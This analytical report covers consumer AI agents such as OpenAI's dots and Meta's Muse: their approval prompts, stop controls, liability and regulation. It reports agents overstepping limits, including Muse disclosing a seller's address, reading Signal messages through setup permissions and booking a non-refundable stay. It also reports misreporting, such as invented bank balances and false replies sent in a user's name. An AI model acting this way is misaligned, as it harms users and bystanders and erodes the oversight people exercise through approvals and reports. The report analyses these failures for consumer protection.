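On 28 September, the day before OpenAI presented dots, a safety executive at the company said OpenAI would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The reason given, as quoted by CBS News, was that the model "didn't quite meet the bar of staying within scope and authorization". Dots launched on the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

Going beyond the scope of a request is a serious failing in a personal agent. An agent asked only to book a room might also cancel a dinner reservation because it clashes with the trip. A model can make this mistake without being attacked or lacking ability, and a more capable model has more ways to make it.

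Sam Altman played the decision down, telling CNBC that the model was "a little bit worse on a few of the evals", meaning the company's tests. If so, OpenAI was right to take the small decline seriously, because a slightly higher error rate means many more mistakes when an agent has millions of users. The decision also shows that a newer model isn't automatically safer in this respect, so a company can't justify asking for confirmation less often just because its model is newer.

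Tom's Guide reports that in simulated workplaces, with the confirmation policy users get by default, OpenAI classed 3 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's outcomes as misaligned, compared with 8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI made these tests deliberately difficult, so 3 per cent is not the rate at which a dot would overstep in ordinary jobs. An agent also has less reason to mention a friend's operation in a simulated workplace.

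By November, dots could also run on another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026). The 3 per cent figure doesn't cover that model.

### Fewer questions in December

When OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers, it said it had made them better at judging when to check with the user. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot is "less likely to ask for permission you've already given" but still checks before "important actions".

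Part of this change is clearly an improvement. If the user has approved a message to a host and the booking site fails to send it, asking her to approve it again wastes her time. Fewer repeated questions might also help her pay attention to the remaining ones, though people in Yan's experiment were no stricter when they saw fewer prompts.

It is hard to decide which permission she has already given. Suppose she approves a message telling one host that she will arrive late. The host declines, and the dot finds another room. Her approval could reasonably cover sending the same message to the second host. It is less clear that it covers a message that also gives her phone number, and it certainly doesn't cover one that explains why her friend needs the ground floor, even though all three are messages to a host about the same trip.

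Most of auto mode's misses came from this judgement, when the reviewer treated a vague request or an earlier approval as covering more than it did. A dot that makes the same mistake treats a single approval as a standing permission, which the user never knowingly gave. She also can't correct the mistake beforehand, because the dot doesn't show the prompt that would have let her notice it.

OpenAI's change could still be worthwhile if dots rarely make this mistake, but a convincing case would need to include how many prompts the change removes and how many of those the user would have declined.

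Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* suggests telling a dot that approving one message doesn't approve later ones, and that a budget isn't permission to spend. Both instructions are clear, and a non-expert could write them. But they are only text that the model has to retain and interpret, like Summer Yue's instruction to wait. On privacy, the article similarly distinguishes telling a dot not to use some information from denying it access.

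### Stopping a task

Yue had to run to her computer because her messages didn't stop OpenClaw. The newer products have proper stop controls, but these don't always do what a worried user would expect.

In Chrome, clicking "Stop" ends Spark's browsing but not its task. Spark then tries to find another way to continue, which Google says may involve the remote browser. To cancel the task, the user has to click a different stop button in Spark's text box. Someone who sees Spark filling in the wrong booking form could click the first button, see the page stop changing and reasonably believe that she has cancelled the task.

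In December, dots gained a view where users can see and stop current tasks. When a user pauses a dot, separately scheduled tasks and work it has passed to other OpenAI products may continue until the user stops them individually. Meta gives Muse users a full record of what the agent has done and plans to do, but its launch post doesn't describe a stop button.

### The weekend trip with Spark and with a dot

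Suppose the user has connected her email and calendar to both products, saved her login for a booking site and changed no other settings. She asks each agent to organise the trip, then goes to cook. The table shows where each would probably stop.

| Step | Gemini Spark | Dot |
|---|---|---|
| Find the dates in her mail | Continues | Continues |
| Search for rooms | Asks her to confirm the browsing task and the sites | Probably continues |
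| Log in to the booking site | Asks to use her saved password, or hands her the browser | Asks to use her saved login |
| Message the host about a late arrival | Asks | Probably asks, unless it decides she has already agreed |
| Pay the €240 deposit | Asks, and may have her enter the card details | Asks |
| Put the trip in her calendar | Probably asks, because this changes her data | Unknown |

Spark would stop about five times and a dot perhaps three times. Spark's first question would come almost immediately, when she might still be holding her phone. If she had already put the phone down, Spark wouldn't have started searching by the time dinner was ready, but the dot would probably have chosen a room and be waiting to log in.

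She would save some time with the dot, but the content of the prompts matters more than their number. If the dot's request reads "Send a message to the host?", she could approve it without learning that the message mentions her friend's operation. If she saw the full text, she could at least object, although many of Hossain and colleagues' participants approved forbidden requests even when they could see the exact details.

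The payment prompt's protection depends on where the user's card is saved. In the United States, the user can pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which requires their approval and a biometric check, such as a fingerprint, for each purchase. That check runs outside the dot, so the dot can't skip it by mistake. Tom's Guide reports that dots can also use cards saved on a merchant's website, again with approval. But if the site already has the card, a single click may complete the payment, so the dot or its reviewer must recognise that click as a purchase before either can ask the user about it. Operator failed at this step when it bought eggs without asking.

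## Failures reported after launch, and the response of platforms

Most of the failures reported in autumn 2026 involved Muse, which had far more downloads than its competitors. In the case explained most fully, Muse acted under a standing permission that its user had misunderstood. In others, it used access it had been given during setup for a new purpose, or gave people false information.

| What Muse did | Likely cause | What the user had allowed | Safeguard in place | Evidence |
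|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a buyer the seller's address and arranged a visit | A standing permission wider than he understood | Marketplace replies without a new request each time | Approval prompts, which that permission turned off for replies | Strong: screenshots, the buyer's account and Meta's review |
| Read Signal messages | A setup permission reused for another purpose | Access to notifications on Android, or to the screen on a Mac | A list of connected apps | Strong that it can; weak on how often it does |
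| Booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay | Unknown | Unknown | Approval of every purchase | Weak: one employee's report |
| Sent messages that seemed to contain other people's data | A false report by the agent, or a leak | No access to a bank account, in one case | A separate virtual machine for each user | Strong that employees complained; unresolved where the data came from |

### The keyboard sale

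Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, listed a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace for CA$15 in late September and let Muse handle the enquiries. Muse agreed a price with a buyer named Usman, gave him the address of Robb's building and arranged for him to come between 8 and 10 that evening. Robb, who was out, did not know about the arrangement.

NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs the evening from Robb's screenshots. Usman arrived at about 9.15 and found nobody there. At 9.27 Robb's account automatically replied, "Yep I'm here!" Usman left at 9.38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse sent him an apology in Robb's name, and only afterwards told Robb what had happened.

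The first reports did not explain why Muse had arranged the pickup. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) left open whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used one that the seller, Robb, had given it. The Guardian later examined the messages, and Robb went through the activity with Meta. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's account, Robb had chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. That permission covered a reply template containing the address he had entered as the pickup location. He had expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer or invited anyone to his building.

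David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, said the company had found "no breach of privacy controls". That may be correct, but it doesn't show that the controls were good. Robb thought he was allowing Muse to answer questions, but the same permission let it accept an offer, disclose where he lived and commit him to being at home.

When Robb asked for an explanation, Muse replied that it had wrongly treated the pickup address and the approval of automatic replies as permission to send buyers the address, according to NTV's *Satış yapacaktı, yapay zeka pazarlık yapıp alıcıyı evine gönderdi* (2026). This reply is weak evidence of why the failure happened, because a model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour without access to the real cause.

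Muse's default settings might have stopped the message. Starry Hope's *Meta Muse on Omarchy Linux as a Web App* (2026) reports that in October the default for connected apps was "Ask for some actions", including those that might share the user's information. "Allow Always" removed that protection for Marketplace replies. The Sentinel, Muse's security agent, may not have helped either, because Robb had granted this permission and the Sentinel checks actions against the permissions the user has granted, according to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026).

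A prompt before Muse sent the address would probably have prevented the visit: "Usman wants to collect the keyboard between 8 and 10 tonight. Send him your address?" Robb could have answered without any technical knowledge, because he knew he would be out. Muse could still have told people, without asking him, whether the keyboard was available, so most enquiries wouldn't have interrupted him.

After the failed pickup, Robb told Muse to stop giving out his address and asked some friends to test whether it had stopped. He says it sent the address to five more people, though nobody seems to have confirmed this independently. If so, the template or the standing permission may still have been active, and his instruction, like Summer Yue's to OpenClaw, was only text in a conversation. Removing the address from the template would have been safer than asking Muse not to send it.

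Muse also suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set for another item, and Meta acknowledged the error, according to Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), an Associated Press story. This failure is harder to blame on user misunderstanding. It should also be easy to prevent, since ordinary software can compare an offer with a minimum and hold any message with a lower price.

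### Signal messages read through a setup permission

On 18 November, Reuters published an investigation based on more than two dozen internal posts about undesired actions by Muse. Many of the posts came from a group where Meta employees report problems to the team building Muse. The Straits Times published the story under the title *Not a-Muse-d!*

One employee, using Muse on her personal phone, received an unexpected reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal. Signal uses end-to-end encryption, so only the devices of the people in a conversation can decrypt the messages. She wrote that she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps". A colleague replied that on Android phones Muse's default setup included permission to read push notifications. Such notifications can show the text of a message after the phone has decrypted it, so Muse didn't have to break the encryption.

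Reuters reproduced this with help from employees of Signal and of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that researches how AI affects society. When the testers asked Muse to read Signal messages, it bypassed the Connector tool, which lets users choose the apps Muse can work with, and used permissions from its setup instead. On Android, it read the notifications. On an Apple laptop, it combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility tools, which help people with disabilities use their computers. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

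These tests are good evidence that Muse could access the messages. They are weaker evidence of how often it reads them without being asked, because the testers asked it to and the employee had not.

Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts said Muse can use other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. Google similarly said that Android users "must deliberately grant permissions" before an app can read notifications. The employee may well have granted the permission during setup and forgotten it. But a non-expert who allows "notifications" could easily think she is letting Muse alert her, when she is letting it read alerts from every other app. Seeing that Signal wasn't among her connected apps, she would reasonably conclude that Muse couldn't read her Signal messages.

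Meta could have prevented this by limiting Muse to the apps on the list of connected apps, so that notifications from other apps never reached it. On Android, a user can also hide message text in her notifications, which would keep Muse from reading it, but she would have to know that Muse could get messages this way.

In September, before these tests, Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc. magazine, reported that Muse had watched notifications on his Mac, including those from Apple's Messages app, without his giving it that access. Meta replied that a user had to enable both a Messages connector and Full Disk Access, a Mac permission that opens nearly all of the computer's files to an app. Shivam (2026), in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*, notes that an app can't grant itself Full Disk Access, which supports Meta's reply for that route. But Reuters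 found a different route to Signal messages on a Mac, so the two settings Meta named may not have been the only way to reach Aten's messages. If Muse did read them, nobody has shown which route it used.

### A booking without permission

The Airbnb case most closely resembles the weekend trip. A Meta employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable stay without permission. Reuters' account doesn't include the price, the employee's instructions or how Muse paid.

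Meta says purchases need the user's approval every time, so either this safeguard failed or Muse took something as approval that the employee hadn't meant that way. Muse may have treated an instruction such as "get the flat near the beach" as approval to pay. It may also have failed to recognise the final click as a purchase, as Operator apparently did when it bought the eggs, but both explanations are guesses. A clearer confirmation prompt would help with a misunderstood instruction, while a misread click would require a payment block outside the model. A refundable room would have limited the loss in either case.

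### Bank balances that belonged to someone else, or to nobody

In November, Muse sent a message about money to a Meta employee who regularly chatted with it about tides and fishing weather. The message gave a Capital One balance of $2,722.58 and a Charles Schwab balance of $5,899.57. He had never shared a bank account with Muse or discussed banking with it, and feared the balances were somebody else's. Other employees received messages about a childcare request they hadn't made, career advice they hadn't sought and products they hadn't ordered.

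Roberts said that many of these messages were hallucinations, made up by the model, and that Meta had already addressed them. Reuters couldn't establish whether the information was invented or came from other accounts. The precision of the figures isn't evidence either way, because a language model can invent a balance to the cent as easily as a round number.

Meta could probably find out by checking whether any connected account held those two balances that day, and whether the figures appeared in the text the model received before it wrote the message. Its public answer covers "many" of the messages and includes no such evidence. In late September, a member of the team behind Muse had described a similar report as a temporary glitch that the company resolved the same day. The message about bank balances came more than a month later, so that fix evidently hadn't ended the problem.

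If the balances belonged to another user, the separation between users' agents had failed, and no approval prompt could have protected that person. If Muse made them up, no one's privacy was breached, but its reports were unreliable, and people depend on an agent's reports to supervise it. Employees also told colleagues that Muse had reported transactions that never happened and invented prices for things they did buy, which cost them money.

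False reports weaken approval prompts too. Suppose the user planning a weekend away gets a prompt from Muse for a €140 deposit, but the host is charging €240. She can read the prompt carefully, approve it and still pay €100 more than she agreed to. If the payment software copied the amount from the booking page instead of letting the model write it, her approval would at least apply to the real price. Similarly, software could require every balance in a bank message to come from an account she had connected, and block the message if she hadn't connected one.

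### People who had agreed to nothing

Usman had never installed Muse or accepted its terms. He brought his wife and daughter to Robb's building, a 30-minute drive according to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*. He thought throughout that he was writing to Robb, but the replies were automatic. They said that Robb was at home, and the later apology gave an excuse for Robb's absence.

Robb suggested labelling such replies "Sent By Muse", according to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*. A label would have told Usman that software had written "I'm here", so he could have asked to hear from Robb before setting off. Labelling would need no decision from Robb, and Meta could presumably add it because it controls Marketplace, its messaging system and Muse. The two men eventually sorted things out, and Usman returned and bought something else.

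The sister who wrote on Signal had no choice either. She picked an encrypted service and may not have known that an agent could read her messages on the other phone. Veronica Rivera, who studies cybersecurity and privacy at Georgia Tech, told the Associated Press that an agent reading someone's inbox also reads what friends and family sent. Those friends and relatives may never have agreed to that. The friend on the weekend trip who is recovering from an operation may also not know if the user lets an agent read about the operation.

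These people can't protect themselves through an agent's settings. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued against industry-wide safety standards, saying that companies already have reasons to build safe products, including the need to earn consumers' trust. That argument is stronger for customers like Robb, who largely disconnected Muse from his apps after the incident, than for Usman, who had no subscription to cancel or apps to disconnect.

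### Demand and the number of failures

People want such an agent. By mid-November they had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times, and Meta had disclosed that about a quarter of account holders came back each day. Meta promoted the app heavily to the 3.6 billion users of its other products, which explains many of the downloads but not why people kept using it. Muse's own alerts may prompt some of the daily visits. In Wallpaper*'s *Extended musings on Meta Muse*, the reviewer described getting many notifications about emails he would otherwise have ignored or deleted.

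Even Robb said he would consider turning Muse back on. His case and the figures suggest that many people will accept some mistakes in exchange for the help, but don't show that those people know what they have allowed the agent to do.

Roberts called the examples in the Reuters story "isolated incidents", and the available evidence can't confirm or refute that. Two dozen internal posts are few compared with millions of downloads, but most users can't post in an employees' feedback group, and many would never notice that an agent had read a notification. Even a rare failure could affect several people a day. If a quarter of four million account holders used Muse on a given day, and it wrongly disclosed an address once in every 100,000 days of individual use, ten people a day would have a problem like Robb's.

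To calculate a proper failure rate, Meta would have to count both the agent's mistakes and its opportunities to make them. It would also have to include cases like Robb's, in which Meta says the controls worked. Meta's terms hold users responsible for what the agent does, so an official count limited to software faults would omit much of what users experience as failures.

### Similar risks in other agents

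Muse's prominence in these reports doesn't prove that it is more dangerous than its rivals. It had a larger public launch, and Reuters obtained internal posts from Meta. OpenAI and Google may have similar posts that no journalist has seen. Dots and Gemini Spark are also mostly limited to paying subscribers, so fewer ordinary users have been able to report problems.

Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'* reports that the desktop apps for OpenClaw and dots, like Muse's, often encourage users to grant Full Disk Access, the permission that worried Apple. In August OpenAI had added an optional feature that lets ChatGPT's Mac app read and send text messages, and ETV Bharat's *Apple Plans Stricter Mac Privacy Controls Amid Growing AI Agent Risks* (2026) notes that the feature also requires Full Disk Access.

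There is less evidence of actual harm from these products. Under30CEO's *AI Agent Security Gets Tougher as Apple Tightens Mac Access* mentions a Wired report about a weakness in ChatGPT's Mac app that might have let attackers reach private data. This was only a possible attack, so it isn't comparable to a buyer standing outside someone's home. Michael and Roesner's finding that Claude created email drafts without the required approval is closer to actual harm, though a draft harms nobody until someone sends it.

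### Apple's new Mac permissions

In October Apple announced, without naming Muse, that it would tighten Full Disk Access because some developers were using it in ways that people didn't fully understand. It warned that the risk would grow as AI agents became more autonomous. Help Net Security's *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (2026) adds that Apple was concerned about the privacy of the people its users write to.

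The new controls appeared on 16 November in a test version of macOS 27.3 for developers. In the previous version, a single permission let an app send email, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control other apps. International Business Times Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* reports that Apple split this permission into one for assistive technology and another, called System & App Protection Override, for automation tools such as agents. The second lets the user choose which apps a tool may control. For example, a user could allow an agent to use Mail but not Messages, and could make it ask each time.

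This is an improvement for non-experts, who can understand "Mail but not Messages" much more easily than "accessibility". For the weekend trip, the user could give the agent access to her mail and calendar and keep it out of her private chats. But if her friend mentioned the operation in an email, permission to use Mail would still expose it. Apple's controls also wouldn't have helped Robb, whose agent sent messages through Marketplace with his approval.

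Apple now encourages people to share only the folders an app needs instead of granting Full Disk Access. Anyone who still wants to grant full access sees a much blunter warning that her Mac "will not be able to protect your data" from the app, according to Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok*. The warning also lists what the app will be able to do, such as read, change, delete and export all her data. People rarely see this warning, so they have less chance to get used to it than to an approval prompt.

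They may get used much sooner to the menu bar indicator that appears when one app controls another through the new override permission. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) reports that early testers disliked being unable to dismiss the indicator, and that one called it "super annoying" for harmless tools such as window managers. A user who sees it all day because of a window manager will probably pay it no more attention when an agent starts reading her mail. A different indicator for agents, naming the app they are controlling, might be more useful.

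Reuters reported that Apple's update effectively closed the route by which Muse had read Signal messages on a Mac. The change applies only to new permissions, so someone who set up an agent in September has to find the old setting and change it herself. When Reuters reported this, the update was still in testing, with a public release expected in December.

The iPhone gives stronger protection without any action by the user. One app can't read another's data by default, and Muse failed to read Signal messages there even when testers asked it to. An iPhone agent can therefore do less with other apps, which is presumably why agent companies also want people to install their software on a computer.

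### Android, Signal and websites that exclude agents

Google told Reuters it was considering changes that would give people more control over what they allow agents to do, but gave no details or date. An obvious first step would be to let Android users choose which apps' notifications an agent receives. A user could then share delivery updates without also sharing her sister's messages.

Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, went further and called for a consistent way for developers to mark their apps as off-limits to agents. Meta and other AI companies would have to respect the mark, and operating systems would enforce it. Enforcement matters most because Muse's own list of connected apps hadn't kept it out of Signal. If the operating system withheld Signal's notifications and hid its windows from agents, they couldn't read either one, however broadly an AI company interpreted a setup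 permission.

This would protect a user who clicked through the setup, and her sister. But it would restrict other people more than they want. Someone who struggles to keep up with messages might choose to let an agent summarise them, and a developer could use the mark to exclude rival agents while giving its own full access. Screen readers for blind people also have to read the text in an app, so the rule would need to distinguish them from agents. A separate permission for assistive technology, like Apple's, could do this if agent companies can't register their products as assistive.

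One compromise would be to block agents from private messaging apps by default and let the device's owner grant access one app at a time. The owner would keep her choice, but she would still be deciding for her friends.

Some banks and retailers have blocked agents on their own initiative, according to Reuters. When Wallpaper*'s reviewer tried Muse, it still could not use Amazon. These companies have reasons besides safety, since a shop may not want another company's software to choose what its customers see. But their blocks work even if the user has granted the agent every permission and it has misunderstood her.

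Blocking an agent also protects only the company's own site. A bank can refuse to let Muse log in, but if it sends balance alerts to an Android phone where Muse can read notifications, the agent may still read the balance. On the weekend trip, a booking site that blocked agents would prevent an unwanted deposit there, but the user would have to book the room herself. Her agent could still email a host directly, and that message could contain her address or her friend's medical news.

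## Spending limits, liability and consumer law

A business that allows AI agents on its website can still end up in a dispute over what one of them bought. In *EqualAI CEO* (2026), Vogel recounts how the investor Jason Yeh asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, leaving him with a $200 cancellation fee he had never approved. The restaurant presumably had no way of knowing that Yeh hadn't asked for a booking.

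Whoever has to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to prevent them, so liability affects the default permissions. A company that had to refund every unwanted purchase would want low spending limits and clear approval prompts. If users bear the loss instead, the company gains more from an agent that rarely interrupts them, and any prompts it keeps also serve as proof that the user agreed. A bank that had to refund agents' mistakes might block agents altogether.

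### Muse's terms in the United States and Britain

Meta's terms make users responsible for what Muse does. According to El Balad's *بوليتيكو*, an Arabic report on Politico's November comparison of the American and British versions, the American terms cap Meta's liability at $250, except for gross negligence, deliberate misconduct or fraud by the company. They also exclude, as far as the law allows, losses from the agent's unintended, mistaken or unauthorised actions. For a wrong booking, the exclusion matters more than the cap because it could leave the user with nothing to claim.

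The British terms have no cap. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, spent several weeks discussing them with Meta before Muse launched there on 24 November. The CMA (2026) said Meta then changed the terms to make them fairer, but didn't list the changes. Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper*, citing Wired, reports that Meta must now use "reasonable skill and care" in providing Muse. The terms still warn that Muse may be inaccurate or fail to complete an action as intended.

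The new wording probably gives British users no new right, because the Consumer Rights Act 2015 already requires businesses to use reasonable care and skill when they supply services to consumers, and doesn't let them contract out of that duty. The standard concerns how carefully Meta built and ran Muse, so a wrong booking doesn't prove a breach by itself. A user would have to show that Meta had been careless, although Meta would hold most of the evidence. No court has yet applied the standard to an AI agent.

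The CMA also says that terms shouldn't surprise consumers about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta promises users in its British launch post that "you stay in control", which few readers would take to mean that they may have to pay for Muse's mistakes.

### Authorising an agent and authorising a purchase

If a user tells an agent to "organise my weekend trip", it may be unclear whether that authorises the agent to pay a host €240. The host needs to know whether the booking binds the user, and the user's bank needs to know whether it owes a refund.

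The host has the easier case. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), explains that American law treats software as an instrument of the person using it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, automated systems can form a contract even if no person was aware of it at the time. The agent also uses the user's own login, so to the host the booking looks like one she made herself.

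A customer's claim against an American bank depends on how she paid. For debit cards and bank transfers, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its rules, known as Regulation E, limit her losses from unauthorised payments. But a payment doesn't count as unauthorised if she gave the person who made it access to her account, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. Official guidance applies this rule even when the person exceeds what she allowed.

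A customer could argue that this exception doesn't cover her agent because software isn't a person. The bank could reply that, in that case, she made the payment herself using a tool. She would bear the loss if the exception applied or if the payment counted as her own.

The Truth in Lending Act limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, unless whoever used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300, and an Alabama appeals court held that the $50 limit didn't protect the cardholder. An AI agent with a saved card and a €300 budget is in a similar position to the associate, although other courts needn't follow that decision or extend it to software.

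British law starts from a position more favourable to the customer. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if she consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the way she agreed with her bank. The use of correct card details doesn't necessarily prove her consent. If she didn't consent, the bank normally has to refund her. The bank could still argue that the agent's consent was hers, or that giving the agent her login was grossly negligent.

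The strength of her claim would vary with what she had told the agent:

| What happened on the trip | Why the payment may count as authorised | Why it may not |
|---|---|---|
| She tapped "yes" to the deposit without reading the prompt | She approved this payment | Only if the prompt misled her, for example about the price |
| She allowed up to €300 for lodging, and the agent booked the wrong weekend | The payment was within her limit | She wanted a room for other dates |
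| She asked only for a search, and the agent paid | She had given it access to her card | She never agreed to buy anything |
| A planted instruction made the agent pay a criminal | The agent used her valid login | An attacker caused the payment |

The first row shows how an approval prompt can work against the user. Media Drum World warns that someone who taps "yes" to a wrong order may find it harder to argue that the mistake wasn't hers. A company can cite the user's approval even if it knows that people read such prompts badly.

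Some banks have started to set out in their customer terms who is liable for what an agent does. Neely (2026) reports in a post on his personal blog, *The first agent payment was a pizza*, that Citi customers who give an outside agent access to their account now bear the losses even if they are hacked. He adds that Wells Fargo holds customers liable for everything their agent does until someone notifies the bank. The Wells Fargo term resembles Regulation E. Citi's may claim more than the law allows, because customers can't sign away their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, and they didn't give the hacker access.

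Other financial companies would rather keep agents out. Vogel, head of the AI governance organisation EqualAI, reports that the brokerage Schwab is blocking unauthorised agents and that JPMorgan Chase won't allow unvetted ones. David Sacks, a White House adviser, objected that customers had shared their data willingly. Both can be right, because a customer may willingly share her password without agreeing to every payment made with it.

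Courts have had few chances to resolve these questions. According to Neely, Uber told investors that outside AI agents booked four rides and placed about 500 food orders in Halloween week, out of roughly 320 million rides and orders, or fewer than two per million.

### Refunds when the seller did nothing wrong

Card protections mostly cover failures by the seller. In Britain, Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes a credit card company liable alongside the seller if the seller misleads the buyer or breaks the contract, on purchases costing more than £100 and up to £30,000. If the agent books the wrong weekend and the host provides the room as booked, Section 75 would probably not help the user, because the host has not broken the contract.

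Section 75 may not help even when the seller is at fault, because it requires a suitable link between the card company and the seller, and a business that handles the payment in between can break that link. Media Drum World reports that, according to the consumer group Which?, nobody yet knows whether Section 75 applies to purchases made through an AI platform. The same uncertainty affects chargeback, a refund process that card networks run under their own rules. Which? still advises people to pay by credit card where possible.

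British shoppers can also cancel most online purchases of goods, such as shoes, within 14 days without giving a reason. This is the most useful protection against an agent's mistake because it applies regardless of who made the mistake. The right excludes accommodation booked for particular dates, so it wouldn't help a non-expert whose agent booked the wrong room for a trip.

### One-time cards and bank mandates

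A payment system can limit losses before anyone has to argue over who bears them. Muse pays with one-time card numbers from Link, a service from the payments company Stripe, so a shop can't charge the same number twice. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) reports that Link also guarantees free returns. These would reverse many mistaken orders for goods but are unlikely to recover a non-refundable deposit.

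Meta allows standing permission for other tasks but not for purchases. That restriction is sensible, though Meta executives acknowledged to Axios that people can start approving requests by reflex. The one-time number doesn't protect someone who approves a wrong purchase that way.

A trial in November tested a limit that doesn't depend on the user's attention. In a test programme run by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, an AI agent bought nine pizzas from Papa John's, paying from a Lloyds account through the payments company TrueLayer. The trial used variable recurring payments, in which a customer lets a payment company repeatedly take differing amounts from a bank account (Tech.eu, *Papa John’s pizza order first UK cardless payment by AI agent*, 2026).

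The customer sets up this permission, called a mandate, in the bank's app and chooses the limits. The bank declines any payment request from the agent that exceeds them, so the limits hold even if someone has tricked the agent. The agent never receives a password, and the customer can cancel the mandate at any time through the shop or the bank, according to The Paypers' *Papa John's, TrueLayer test AI-led Pay by Bank*.

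Suppose a user's agent proposes 20 purchases a month, averaging £15 each, and she approves one of them without reading it. Her card has £3,000 of available credit, and she has limited her bank mandate to £50 per payment and £400 per month. These figures are invented. For the table, also suppose that each one-time card works only for the price she approved.

| Payment design | The most she can lose in a month, before refunds |
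|---|---|
| One-time card for each approved purchase | £3,000, if the careless approval is for a purchase that uses all her credit |
| Bank mandate, with approval of each purchase | £50, from one wrong payment at the limit |
| Bank mandate, without approvals | £400, if every payment is wrong |

The approval prompts reduce the number of wrong purchases, and the mandate limits their cost. One careless approval in 20 is also optimistic, since people approved 24 per cent of forbidden requests even with the best display Hossain and colleagues tested. If the user did no better and every request that month was wrong, about five would get through, costing her up to £250 with both controls in place. If she approved nearly everything, the monthly limit would still cap her losses at £400.

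The worst case understates how useful approvals are. If one proposed purchase in 100 is wrong, an agent that buys without asking will make a wrong purchase about every five months. If she has to approve each purchase and does so carelessly one time in 20, a wrong purchase will go through about once every eight years. If each wrong purchase costs £15, approvals save her an average of £2.85 a month and take ten minutes a month, at half a minute each. A user could reasonably choose the mandate alone for small purchases, but would probably want both controls for anything expensive.

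A £50 limit on the mandate would block the deposit for the weekend trip, so she would have to raise it and might forget to lower it afterwards. The bank can also set a separate limit for each shop, but with ten such mandates, each allowing £400 a month, she could lose £4,000 in a month, more than the credit on her card. Bank payments also don't qualify for Section 75 protection.

A company could also add a monthly limit to one-time cards. TechRadar's *Nine Papa John's pizzas, no credit card* reports that the customers confirmed their order before the agent paid, so the trial did not test unsupervised spending.

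Under the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible if an agent it uses breaks the law. The pizza agent belonged to Papa John's, so if it had misled customers about the pizzas, they could have complained to the company. Someone whose own agent orders the wrong pizza has a weaker complaint against the shop.

### The test Meta declined

The FCA also wanted to examine Muse before its British launch. *Meta sa nej till test av AI-agent* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that Colin Payne, the FCA's head of innovation, said at a panel discussion in November that Meta had declined a joint test. According to Media Drum World, Payne said that such tests usually take weeks or months to plan and that Meta had told the FCA about the launch only the month before. Meta replied that it had "engaged constructively" with regulators.

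A voluntary test could have produced independent evidence about how Muse handles payments, including whether it always asks before buying. The test might well have delayed the launch beyond Black Friday, which was three days later, and declining it doesn't show that Muse is unsafe. Britain's data protection regulator did get Meta to agree to voluntary monitoring and reporting, according to Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026).

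On launch day, the FCA warned technology companies that they may need its authorisation if their agents provide payment services or financial advice. It told consumers to find out what protections, "if any", they have, according to CNA's *AI agents could trigger financial regulation for tech firms, UK watchdog says*. The FCA also asked banks and other financial firms to consider whether they should accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and what liabilities that could create, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*.

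Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA plans to work with industry and other regulators on a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability. The FCA is not yet asking for new powers over AI. Until that framework exists, companies have to apply existing rules, and British regulators expect them to check each product change against those rules. Legal 500 notes that an update which reduces human oversight can alter the legal position even if the product's purpose stays the same. A company that makes its agent ask for confirmation less often may therefore need a new legal assessment.

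### Whether the EU's oversight rule applies

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. It also mentions automation bias. This duty seems well suited to personal agents, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the Act classifies systems by their intended use, as Genasci Smith and colleagues point out.

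The high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and certain regulated products. They don't include organising a trip, answering mail or shopping, so the duty probably doesn't apply to an ordinary personal agent. Ranking applicants for a babysitting job looks more like hiring, but the classification would still depend largely on what the provider had designed and marketed the agent to do. The Act also exempts people acting privately from the duties it places on organisations that use AI.

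The duty doesn't apply yet because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI. The amendment that delayed them entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

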